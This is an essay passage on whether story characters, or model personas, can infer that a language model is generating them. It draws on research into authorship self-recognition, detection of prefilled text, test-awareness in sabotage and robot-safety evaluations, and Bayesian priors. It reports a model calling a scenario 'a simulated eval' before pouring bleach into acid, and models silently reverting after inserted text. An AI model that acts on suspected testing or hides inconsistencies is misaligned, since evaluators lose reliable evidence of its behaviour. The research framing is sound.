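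Llama-3.1-70B did much better on a different version of the task. In a companion study, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), it summarised news articles in one sentence each. When later shown a single one of these summaries, the model put the probability that it had written the summary at 85% to 88%, if it had been generated at a temperature of 1 or lower. For sentences written by people the probability was low, averaging 16% in one set of twenty. The model was thus about five times as likely to claim authorship of its own sentence as of a person's.

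But the model was just as likely to identify its base model's summaries as its own. It seems to judge whether it could have written a sentence rather than whether it did. This may also explain much of the gap between G.'s results and those of Bai and colleagues, since an Assistant's summary is easier to tell from a journalist's than from those of nine other Assistants that write in much the same way.

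The model doesn't claim to have written a text just because the text has low entropy. It predicts famous passages from Shakespeare or the Declaration of Independence with great certainty, because it has memorised them, yet it gave almost no probability to having written them. It also denied writing its own summaries when G. had sampled them at a temperature of 2.5 or more. Such gibberish is strong evidence of sampling for a character in the text, but the model would be unlikely to recognise the text as its own.

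G. then asked Llama the same question in character. Llama wrote summaries as 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare, and judged who had written them, both as each persona and as the plain Assistant. The Assistant claimed the librarian's sentences as its own 89% of the time and the pirate's 5%. The pirate claimed 97% of the dragon's sentences, but the dragon claimed only 30% of the pirate's.

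A simple rule based on familiarity would have each persona claim whatever it finds easy to predict. That rule failed for the colourful personas. A better predictor for a persona $e$ reading a text $x$ was

$$\Delta H_A=H_{\text{Assistant}}(x)-H_e(x)$$

where each term is the model's average entropy on the text when it reads in that role. A pirate tends to claim a sentence that he reads with more certainty than the Assistant would. G. tried 22 other personas in place of the Assistant, and none worked as well across the colourful characters.

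G. suggests that the model runs something like a likelihood-ratio test with only two candidates, the current character and the Assistant. On this account, a pirate character claims a dragon's boast as his own because it sounds nothing like the Assistant. The evidence is mostly correlational and comes from one model. A rule fitted to the other personas predicted a left-out persona's claims only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.47. If G. is right, a character who recognises a page as his own may have established only that the Assistant wouldn't have written it.

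### Text that someone else inserted

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested a related ability, whether models notice words in their own replies that they did not produce. Lindsey inserted a random word as Claude models' reply, then asked whether they had meant to say it. They typically said it was an accident. When Lindsey added a representation of the word to the model's earlier activations, Claude Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes made up a reason for it.

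The model thus compares the word with what it was about to say, much as Llama compared an inserted answer with its intended topic. The comparison does not seem to rely on surprise, even though inserted words are usually improbable. In G. and Lindsey's test, altering the stored question reversed Llama's verdict even when the answer was already complete.

They then split the alteration into one part along the directions that represent surprise and entropy and another containing everything else. The first part left the verdict unchanged, while the second reproduced the whole effect. Llama therefore seems to make the comparison when asked, through a different mechanism from the one that changes its entropy as it reads.

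Explicit reports can still depend on entropy. In G.'s authorship test, pushing the network along an entropy-related direction lowered the rate at which it claimed authorship from 99% to 5%, both for its own summaries and for human ones. The push also worked when G. applied it only to the words before the summary. The model seems to answer "Did you write this sentence?" and "Did someone insert this opening?" in different ways, even though the questions look similar.

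Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured how often newer models notice text inserted into their earlier replies. They used harmless choices, such as between independent and big-budget video games, on which a model gave the same answer across seven rewordings. They then inserted text in which the Assistant argued for the opposite choice, and later asked the model whether it had written all of its earlier words. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing a reply that had not been altered.

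A test with no false alarms doesn't prove that they never happen. If a model raised none in 327 untouched replies, the smallest number of questions the researchers accepted for any model, its true rate could still be about 0.9%. Even at that rate, a verdict of "not me" would be roughly 10 to 38 times as likely after an insertion as without one. A verdict of "me" is weak evidence that nothing was inserted, because the model also gives it after most insertions. Detection also depends heavily on the question. Under the most helpful prompt, Opus 4.5 caught 95% of insertions in its reasoning.

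Models almost never mentioned the foreign text unless asked. When the researchers replaced one of the Assistant's turns in longer conversations, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on it without being asked. Wang and colleagues also found that a model may drift back to its usual opinion without comment. With two of their three methods, Opus 4.5 did this in about a quarter of cases while saying, when asked, that all the words were its own.

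Suppose the harbourmaster hates boats for forty pages of his diary, and then a person adds a page in which he longs to go to sea. On this evidence, he will probably not say that someone has tampered with his diary. He may go back to hating boats on the next page, and would then seem inconsistent to a reader.

### Temperature and introspection

A model can guess its own temperature from the text alone. Lindsey counts a self-report as introspective only if the model couldn't have inferred it from its own earlier output. By that rule, Gemini was not introspecting in Comșa and Shanahan's test when it correctly judged its temperature after writing a wild sentence about elephants. Song and colleagues had made a similar objection.

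This dispute matters less than it seems to for the evidence a character has, because a character can learn something true about itself from text that anyone else could read. If a diary slides into nonsense, that is evidence of a high sampling temperature for every reader, including the diary's supposed author. Introspection would add evidence that no other reader has.

### Remarks that a setting is artificial

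Safety researchers often place models in invented situations, some of which closely resemble that of a character in a story. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether models would sabotage research at an AI company. In these tests, a second language model writes the user's messages and the output of every tool that the tested model calls (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Everything the Assistant encounters is therefore text that someone wrote in advance or that a language model sampled.

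A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it reasoned before answering. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%, respectively. Because these remarks were unprompted, they are the nearest measured equivalent of a character saying that the world seems fake, though a model can suspect a test without having any view about who wrote its surroundings.

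Souly and colleagues also tested how well models could recognise a test when a machine had written the user and the tools. They took ordinary coding sessions in which the institute's staff had used Claude, had their system simulate the same tasks, and asked models which of two sessions was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than guessing. Models picked out the simulated session more often when it offered a chance to sabotage safety research. The subject of the task apparently made them more suspicious than the machine-written user and tools did.

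Surroundings generated by a model can still be clumsy. The researchers built their system because the standard version of their software often produced suspiciously convenient tools, fake-looking output and users who didn't behave like people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged sessions from the improved system less test-like in 74% of comparisons. In a story, a similar flaw might be that the harbourmaster always finds the key in the first drawer he opens.

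A robot study, *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), provides similar evidence. It gave models everyday instructions that were dangerous in context, such as preparing a buffer solution from two bottles that turn out to hold bleach and hydrochloric acid. Among episodes with visible reasoning, the reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of those that called for a single answer and 6% of those in which it controlled a robot step by step. Most of these remarks came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The rates are weak evidence about OpenAI's models, which rarely returned their reasoning.

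The models rarely remarked that the robot's world was simulated, although its camera images didn't look like photographs. In early versions of the test, a hazard that appeared immediately often made them suspicious, so Alt put one or two harmless chores before it. Opening with a moral dilemma seems to give away a simulation more than unrealistic images do.

Models sometimes remark that their situation looks staged. This is reasonable to notice, but it is evidence of contrivance rather than sampling, since human novelists also make sure that something goes wrong in the first chapter. Such remarks can also be wrong, as when Gemini 3 disbelieved real headlines from 2025, and they may not change what the model does. In one episode, DeepSeek called the environment "a simulated eval" in its reasoning, wondered what the testers wanted, and then had the robot pour the bleach into the acid.

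### When a signal becomes evidence for a character

A character can use a signal inside the network as evidence only if the signal can affect what the character says or does. Llama's entropy-related signal can affect its answers when someone asks about authorship, since manipulating the signal changed those answers. But it changed them for human sentences as well as the model's own, so a signal that affects a claim doesn't necessarily make the claim accurate. When nobody asks, surprise can still make the next words more or less predictable, but that change isn't a comment on the text. If an inserted page makes the harbourmaster's next sentence more erratic, the signal has affected his words without giving him anything he could reason from.

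The likelihood ratio gives a stricter test. If the character writes "I don't remember writing this" after 2% of inserted pages and 2% of his own, the ratio is 1. The remark then carries no information about whether a page was inserted, even if a researcher could clearly see the difference inside the network. If the rates were 9% and 0.9%, the ratio would be 10, and the remark would be worth taking seriously as evidence of insertion.

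Recognising his own diary wouldn't help the harbourmaster much, because a real harbourmaster also finds his own prose familiar, as does a good novelist's harbourmaster. Unexpected familiarity in other people's words would set a sampled world apart. His brother's letter, the newspaper and the stranger's gossip on the quay would all come from the same model as his diary, and that model might slightly recognise them all as its own work.

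This is possible in principle, since in G. and Lindsey's experiments a model had lower entropy on its own text even when it wrote as a pirate. However, entropy rose when the writing and reading personas differed, so the brother's letter might seem less familiar than the diary. One could test this by having a model write a story in which half of the letters came from a different model, and checking whether the harbourmaster treats those letters differently. He would have to do so without anyone outside the story asking about them, and the pirate who took credit for the dragon's sentences gives some reason to doubt that he would.

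## How far the signs together support the inference

A character may come across more than one sign. Suppose that in 1884 a visitor leaves a mobile phone on the harbourmaster's desk, and nothing in the story explains it. That evening the harbourmaster opens his diary and finds a page filled with one sentence, repeated word for word. To judge how strongly these two signs together point to a language model, he needs a prior probability for each hypothesis and a way to combine the two likelihood ratios.

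### A worked example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. Before anything odd happens, the probability that the text records real events is 60%, that a person made it up 39%, and that a language model sampled it 1%. An unexplained phone turns up in one in a million real records, one in 1,000 human stories and one in 100 sampled ones. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each hypothesis $h$ after the evidence $e$:

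$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{P(h)\,P(e\mid h)}{\sum_{h'}P(h')\,P(e\mid h')}$$

The loop is 100 times as likely in a sampled text as in either of the others.

| Hypothesis | Before | Before × chance of a phone | After the phone | After the phone and the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real record | 60% | 0.0000006 | 0.1% | 0.006% |
| Human fiction | 39% | 0.00039 | 79.5% | 3.8% |
| Machine sample | 1% | 0.0001 | 20.4% | 96.2% |

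The phone nearly rules out the real record, but most of the probability shifts to the novelist. A phone is ten times as likely to appear in the machine's text as in the novelist's, but the novelist was 39 times as likely as the machine to begin with, so the novelist is still about four times as likely. The loop then makes the machine more likely than the novelist.

If the machine hypothesis instead starts at a probability of one in 10,000, with the difference added to human fiction, the phone raises it only to 0.25%, and the loop then raises it to 20%. Two people who agree completely about the evidence can therefore end up at 96% and 20% because they started from different probabilities.

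### Which texts to count

One way to choose a prior is to take a collection that the story belongs to, which statisticians call a *reference class*, and find out how much of it is machine-written.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the public web is machine-written. They ran two detectors over about 5 million pages from Common Crawl, an open archive of the web. They corrected for the detectors' errors using labelled texts and pages from before 2022, when almost nothing on the web was machine-written. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used the same archive and one of the same detectors, but reported the share of pages that the detector flagged. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a detector over the full text of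 14,419 self-published genre novels sold on Amazon.

| Reference class | Share with detected AI text | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All web pages, August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Pages only in English | 32.8% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Government (.gov) pages | 5.8% | Visokay and colleagues |
| English-language pages, July 2026 | about 10% | The Next Web, reporting Pew's figures |
| The same, published since ChatGPT's release | over a third | Pew Research Center |
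| Self-published genre novels, 2023 to 2026 | 20% with more than a quarter AI text, 17.1% with less | Chakrabarty and colleagues |

The two web estimates for English-language pages of any age differ by a factor of three. Part of the gap may come from the error correction and from differences in what the studies count, since Visokay and colleagues include pages that a person wrote and a model only revised. Both studies probably miss most text from base models, because current detectors tend to classify it as human writing.

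The 1% in the worked example now looks low for a recent text. Suppose the harbourmaster is in one of those self-published novels, so the text is not a real record. If we count the 20% of those novels with substantial AI text as machine samples, the machine hypothesis starts at 20%. The phone raises it to 71%, and the loop raises it to 99.6%. Counting them this way favours the machine hypothesis, since a novel with 30% AI text may have a human-written chapter about the harbour.

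The starting probability that a book contains substantial AI text also depends on how the reader came across it. Such books were 20% of the titles, but only 12.1% of sales and 10% of the best-selling 5% of titles. Someone who picks a title at random from the catalogue should therefore start from a higher probability than someone who finds a copy on a train.

A reader can often narrow the class by date. If a library bought the book in 1995, no sign in the text can make it likely that a language model wrote it. The harbourmaster can't do this, because the story being set in 1884 is no evidence of when the text was written. A character in a story set in 2026 might know the share of machine-written text, but would know it from training data that is already old. Visokay and colleagues put the recent growth at 8.1 percentage points a year, so a figure that is a year out of date would be about eight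 points too low.

Most machine-written fiction may never be published. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) studied over 500,000 English conversations with ChatGPT that users had agreed to share. More than a third involved generating some kind of fiction, and a few heavy users were responsible for much of it. One of them asked more than 30 times for nearly the same story, in which a news editor called Meredith Lexington travels back to 1994 and tries to stop her parents' forced marriage. Every version of Meredith would belong in a count of characters, even though a count of published books would include none of them. The users in this study had sought out a free interface on a site for AI developers, so their habits may not be typical. Nobody seems to have counted characters across human and machine fiction.

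Readers of real stories have the same difficulty. Visokay and colleagues mention that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the question is still open. If a flag has a likelihood ratio of 74, as one from Binoculars did in an earlier test, it makes machine authorship 80% likely when 5% of such stories are machine-written, and 27% likely when 0.5% are. Without an estimate of that share, a flag settles very little, and nobody has published one for prize-winning short stories.

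### A general share or one's own position

Philosophers have debated whether to reason from a general share in a related case, that of people who might be living in a computer simulation. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, supposes that advanced civilisations could simulate the whole mental history of their ancestors. The share of people with human-type experiences who are simulated is then

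$$f_{sim}=\frac{f_P\,f_I\,\bar N_I}{f_P\,f_I\,\bar N_I+1}$$

where $f_P$ is the fraction of civilisations that reach such a stage, $f_I$ is the fraction of those that want to run the simulations, and $\bar N_I$ is the average number that an interested civilisation runs. If 10% get there, 1% of those are interested and each runs a million, the share is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. Because $\bar N_I$ could be enormous, Bostrom concludes that almost no civilisations get there, or almost none of those that do are interested, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

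To get from the share to a belief about oneself, he adds a "bland indifference principle":

$$Cr(SIM\mid f_{sim}=x)=x$$

Here $Cr$ is the credence, or degree of belief, one should have. Bostrom illustrates this with a gene sequence that has no visible effects. If 30% of people carry it and you have never been tested, your credence that you carry it should be 30%.

The principle is hard to apply to the harbourmaster. Bostrom counts minds and assumes that a computer would produce experiences if it reproduced a human brain in enough detail, perhaps down to single synapses. A language model writing a diary entry doesn't reproduce a brain in this way. If characters have no experiences, the principle doesn't cover them, however many there are. The share of sampled texts can still serve as a prior for where a text came from, which is all the worked example needs.

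Bostrom also restricts the principle to people with no information about which group they belong to. In *Are You a Sim?*, Brian Weatherson argues that someone with particular information about whether they have a property should rely on it instead of the general proportion. The phone and the loop are information of this kind. In a Bayesian calculation, though, the general proportion still sets the starting odds, and the signs then change them. The two views are closer than they seem if "particular information" also includes whatever lets someone pick a narrower class.

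For the Assistant in a chat log, nearly all the support for the inference comes from the kind of text it appears in. People write some of these dialogues by hand as training examples, but models produce most of the replies labeled "Assistant". An Assistant that knows this can be confident, even before it sees any loops or anachronisms, that a model is sampling its words.

Birch, in *On the simulation argument and selective skepticism*, attacks the step from the share of observers who are simulated to the belief that we probably are. He objects that Bostrom trusts our evidence about what computers can do but treats the same evidence as useless for telling whether we are simulated. Bostrom (2025) answers a similar objection in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*. If we are in a simulation, then simulations exist and the third of his possibilities is true. If we aren't, our evidence about computers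 is sound and the argument still holds.

A character could try the same reply. Suppose Meredith reads in a newspaper that a quarter of web pages contain machine-written text. If her world is real, the figure is probably about right. If a model is sampling her, it is sampling the newspaper too, and the figure could be anything. In that case at least one sampled text exists, since she is in it, but she learns nothing reliable about how many others there are. So she can use the reply to defend the claim that sampled texts exist, but not to set a prior.

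### Glitches that nobody removes

Bostrom is sceptical of people who say they have seen glitches in reality. Such reports would occasionally occur in a real world too. He thinks hallucination, false memory and fraud would explain them better than a fault in the program, even in a simulated world.

This changes the figures in the worked example. The one-in-a-million figure was the chance of an actual phone in a real record, but the harbourmaster knows only that he *seems* to have a phone on his desk. If one real harbourmaster in 1,000 would at some point have an equally strange experience through fever, drink or an elaborate hoax, the probabilities given his evidence become 55% for the real record, 36% for the novelist and 9% for the machine. He could get better evidence by asking his clerk to describe the object, though in a generated story the model would also write the clerk's answer.

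Bostrom's second reason is that the simulators could hide an anomaly by editing the memory of anyone who noticed it, or by going back a few seconds and running the simulation again. In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers argues more generally that nobody can rule out a perfect simulation, because any evidence against it could itself be simulated.

Plain sampling never goes back, so a glitch is better evidence of a language model than of Bostrom's simulators, who would have removed it. But someone using Loom can also remove a glitch, by returning to the last good sentence and trying another branch. The harbourmaster would not remember the branch with the phone in it, so he can infer almost nothing from remembering a world without glitches.

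### Signs that come together

Multiplying the ratios for the phone and the loop assumed that, under each hypothesis, one doesn't make the other more or less likely. Without that assumption, the joint ratio for two signs $a$ and $b$ is

$$\frac{P(a,b\mid M)}{P(a,b\mid H)}=\frac{P(a\mid M)}{P(a\mid H)}\times\frac{P(b\mid a,M)}{P(b\mid a,H)}$$

where $M$ is the machine and $H$ the human author. The last factor compares how often the second sign appears in texts that already contain the first.

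Characters often react to a slip with confusion, and a character who sees both should count them as one sign. Suppose that half of all stories with an unexplained phone, human or sampled, go on to have someone ask whether this is a dream, and that hardly any other stories do. The phone is ten times as likely in sampled text, and so is the remark, taken alone. But once the phone has appeared, the remark is equally likely either way, so the two together still favor a machine by only a factor of ten. Multiplying the two factors would give 100 and wrongly put the probability of a machine at 72% instead of 20%.

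Similarly, the loop's forty identical sentences count as one piece of evidence. After a few copies the next one is nearly certain, so the harbourmaster shouldn't multiply by a new likelihood ratio for each.

Signs with a common cause can be stronger or weaker evidence together than they appear to be, depending on where the common cause is. If a weak model tends both to produce anachronisms and to get stuck in loops, a machine is more likely to produce the pair than multiplying the separate probabilities suggests, which strengthens the case for machine sampling. Temperature probably has the opposite effect, since high settings produce more anachronisms and low ones more loops. Nobody seems to have measured how often the two occur in the same story.

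The inference weakens more if the two signs have a common cause in human fiction. A novelist writing about a man who discovers that a language model is inventing him will include a phone and a loop on purpose. Suppose that loops occur in one sampled story in 100 and one ordinary human story in 10,000. If the signs are independent, the pair is 1,000 times as likely in a sampled story as in a human one. But if one human story in 200,000 includes both deliberately, the pair becomes about fifty times as common in human fiction and the ratio drops to about 20. The probability that a machine generated the story is then 33% instead of 96%.

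Further signs can weaken the inference more, because a text that contains every known sign starts to look like the work of a person who has read a list of them. In about a quarter of the open-ended stories that four recent models wrote, someone is called Elias. If the novelist knows this and gives the lighthouse keeper that name, a quarter of the sampled stories with a phone and a loop will also have an Elias, but all of the deliberate imitations will. The probability that a machine wrote the story then falls to about 11%.

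### Three conclusions of increasing difficulty

A character might infer that its world is invented, that a language model is sampling the text, or that a particular model is sampling it. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and the signs don't support all three equally.

| What a character could notice | "This world is invented" | "A machine is inventing it" | "This particular model is" |
|---|---|---|---|
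| A modern object in 1884, or a sudden jump in place | Strong, if nobody is dreaming or mistaken | Weak | Almost nothing |
| A town or a friend's name that changes | Moderate, since memory also fails | Weak | Almost nothing |
| A long, pointless loop in a diary | Weak, since illness or a prank would explain it | Strong, if the loop isn't deliberate | Slight, since some models loop far more than others |
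| Stock names | Weak | Strong, for someone who knows the habit | Some, since favourite names differ |
| Coin flips that switch too often | Strong after many flips | Weak, since people invent flips in a similar way | Nothing without each model's switching rate |
| No memory of recent public events | Weak | Weak | A rough date for the training cutoff |

The first conclusion is the easiest to draw because it holds whether the author is a human or a machine. In the worked example, these two possibilities together have 99.9% of the probability after the evidence of the phone, and the split between them doesn't matter. The inference can still go wrong, as when Gemini 3 mistook real headlines for fiction because it had not allowed for the time since its training.

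The best signs for the second conclusion are ones that a person would find tedious to write or wouldn't think of, such as a sentence copied two hundred times. A message in the sky saying that a language model had written everything would be weaker evidence, because any human author could put one in a story. The same applies to the window that Bostrom imagines popping up in front of someone to announce that they are living in a computer simulation, though it would be excellent evidence in real life.

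Suppose the harbourmaster is 96% sure that a machine generated the text, and that 20 models are equally likely to have done so. Each model then has a probability of about 5%. If a character's name is five times as common in one model's stories as in the others', finding it in the text raises that model's probability to 20%. To be 95% sure which of the 20 it is, he would need signs that together are 361 times as likely under one model as under each of the others.

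A model can have relevant knowledge about style. In *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, a page of forum posts, Janus claims that the base version of GPT-4 could often tell who had written a text, and offers to share the prompts so others can check. But a model tends to know its predecessors better than itself, as when GPT-3 got stuck repeating "and" and this led to a sentence about GPT-2. A character reasoning perfectly from the same knowledge would probably have made the same mistake. Even a complete list of candidates may not be enough, because when other researchers asked ten recent models to pick the author of a text from a list, the models did no better than chance.

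### The Harry Potter chapter

GPT-3 and Janus wrote the best-known passage in which characters apparently work out their situation. It imitates *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. Astral Codex Ten presents it as the closest the blog's writer had seen characters come to working out that they are in GPT-3.

During Professor Quirrell's lecture on a magical book with many possible stories, a slide begins to type itself and describes a "nonsense machine" that tells stories in which effects come before their causes. Quirrell snatches the slide away. He tells Harry that he is "constantly creating facts" by what he thinks and that part of him has dreamed the universe into existence. When he asks what Harry has just seen, Harry guesses that writing on magical pages creates a universe as someone reads them.

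Much of this is a fair description of sampling if the magic is read as a metaphor, but it is weaker as an inference. Harry sees one odd event, the slide, in a world where enchanted objects are ordinary, so the event barely favours any hypothesis over another. His answer mostly repeats what Quirrell has just taught him about how the pages work, and neither of them says that a machine is producing the classroom. Quirrell's remark about dreaming comes nearest to the first conclusion, but it makes Harry the dreamer. No one in the quoted passage reaches the second or third conclusion.

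Selection makes the chapter even harder to use as evidence, because Janus picked it from many branches and the blog quoted only the best parts. In *Good AI samples*, Gwern suggests measuring such choices in *bits*, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Choosing one of four continuations is two bits, so doing it at ten points in a story is 20 bits, which is as selective as taking the best of about a million finished stories. These numbers are only illustrative, because the blog doesn't give the number of branches Janus tried. The total would also leave out any branches Janus explored and then abandoned.

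If someone publishes one remark from a million samples, that remark might appear in only one of them or in every second one. A commenter in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3* points out that publishing the whole session wouldn't show which, because people also choose which session to publish, and nobody wants to read all the dull ones.

The blog's other example, loops that end with a sentence about language models, reportedly happens without any such effort. The report may be accurate, but it is an anecdote, with no count of the loops that ended differently. These cases show that GPT-3 could produce such text. To learn how often a character draws the conclusion, and whether more signs make that more likely, someone would have to fix the prompt and settings in advance, sample perhaps a thousand continuations and report them all.

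### The best case for the inference, and the best case against it

The inference is most likely to succeed when a small open model or a base model generates a long, unedited diary whose fictional writer lives in the 2020s and has heard of language models. Unlike most characters, he can reread the wording, and he has a reasonable prior. No single sign has to be decisive, because the likelihood ratios of independent signs multiply. Five such signs, each four times as likely from a machine as from a person, give a combined ratio of 1,024, which turns the odds of 1 to 39 in the worked example into about 26 to 1.

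He can also collect evidence on purpose by flipping a coin. With the switching rates assumed earlier, 70% for a model and 60% for a person, 300 flips would typically favour the machine over a novelist by a factor of about 600. This is also a good answer to the worry about planted signs, because a novelist who could easily put in a phone or a loop is unlikely to fake a slight statistical bias across 300 flips to mislead a reader who counts them.

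However, nearly every ratio in the argument, including the one for coin flips, depends on a rate that nobody has measured. Slightly more is known about how often machines loop or contradict themselves, but the rates vary so much between models that a figure for one may be useless for another. For people, there isn't even a rough estimate of how often long accidental loops occur. If five of the ratios were each too high by a factor of three, the total would be too high by a factor of 243, and correcting it would reduce it from 1,024 to about 4.

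The diarist also can't check his count of the flips independently, because the model writes the count too. If the model miscounts, he may report a bias that isn't there, which a reader could discover by recounting the flips.

For a polished story from a large commercial model, the case against the inference seems clearly stronger. Loops are very rare, contradictions are uncommon, and many of the remaining signs are in the style of the narration, which the characters can't read. A harbourmaster in such a story may have no sign to go on except that his neighbour is called Elias. If the story is set in 1884, he has also never heard of a language model, so the most he could reasonably conclude from a phone on his desk is that somebody is making him up.
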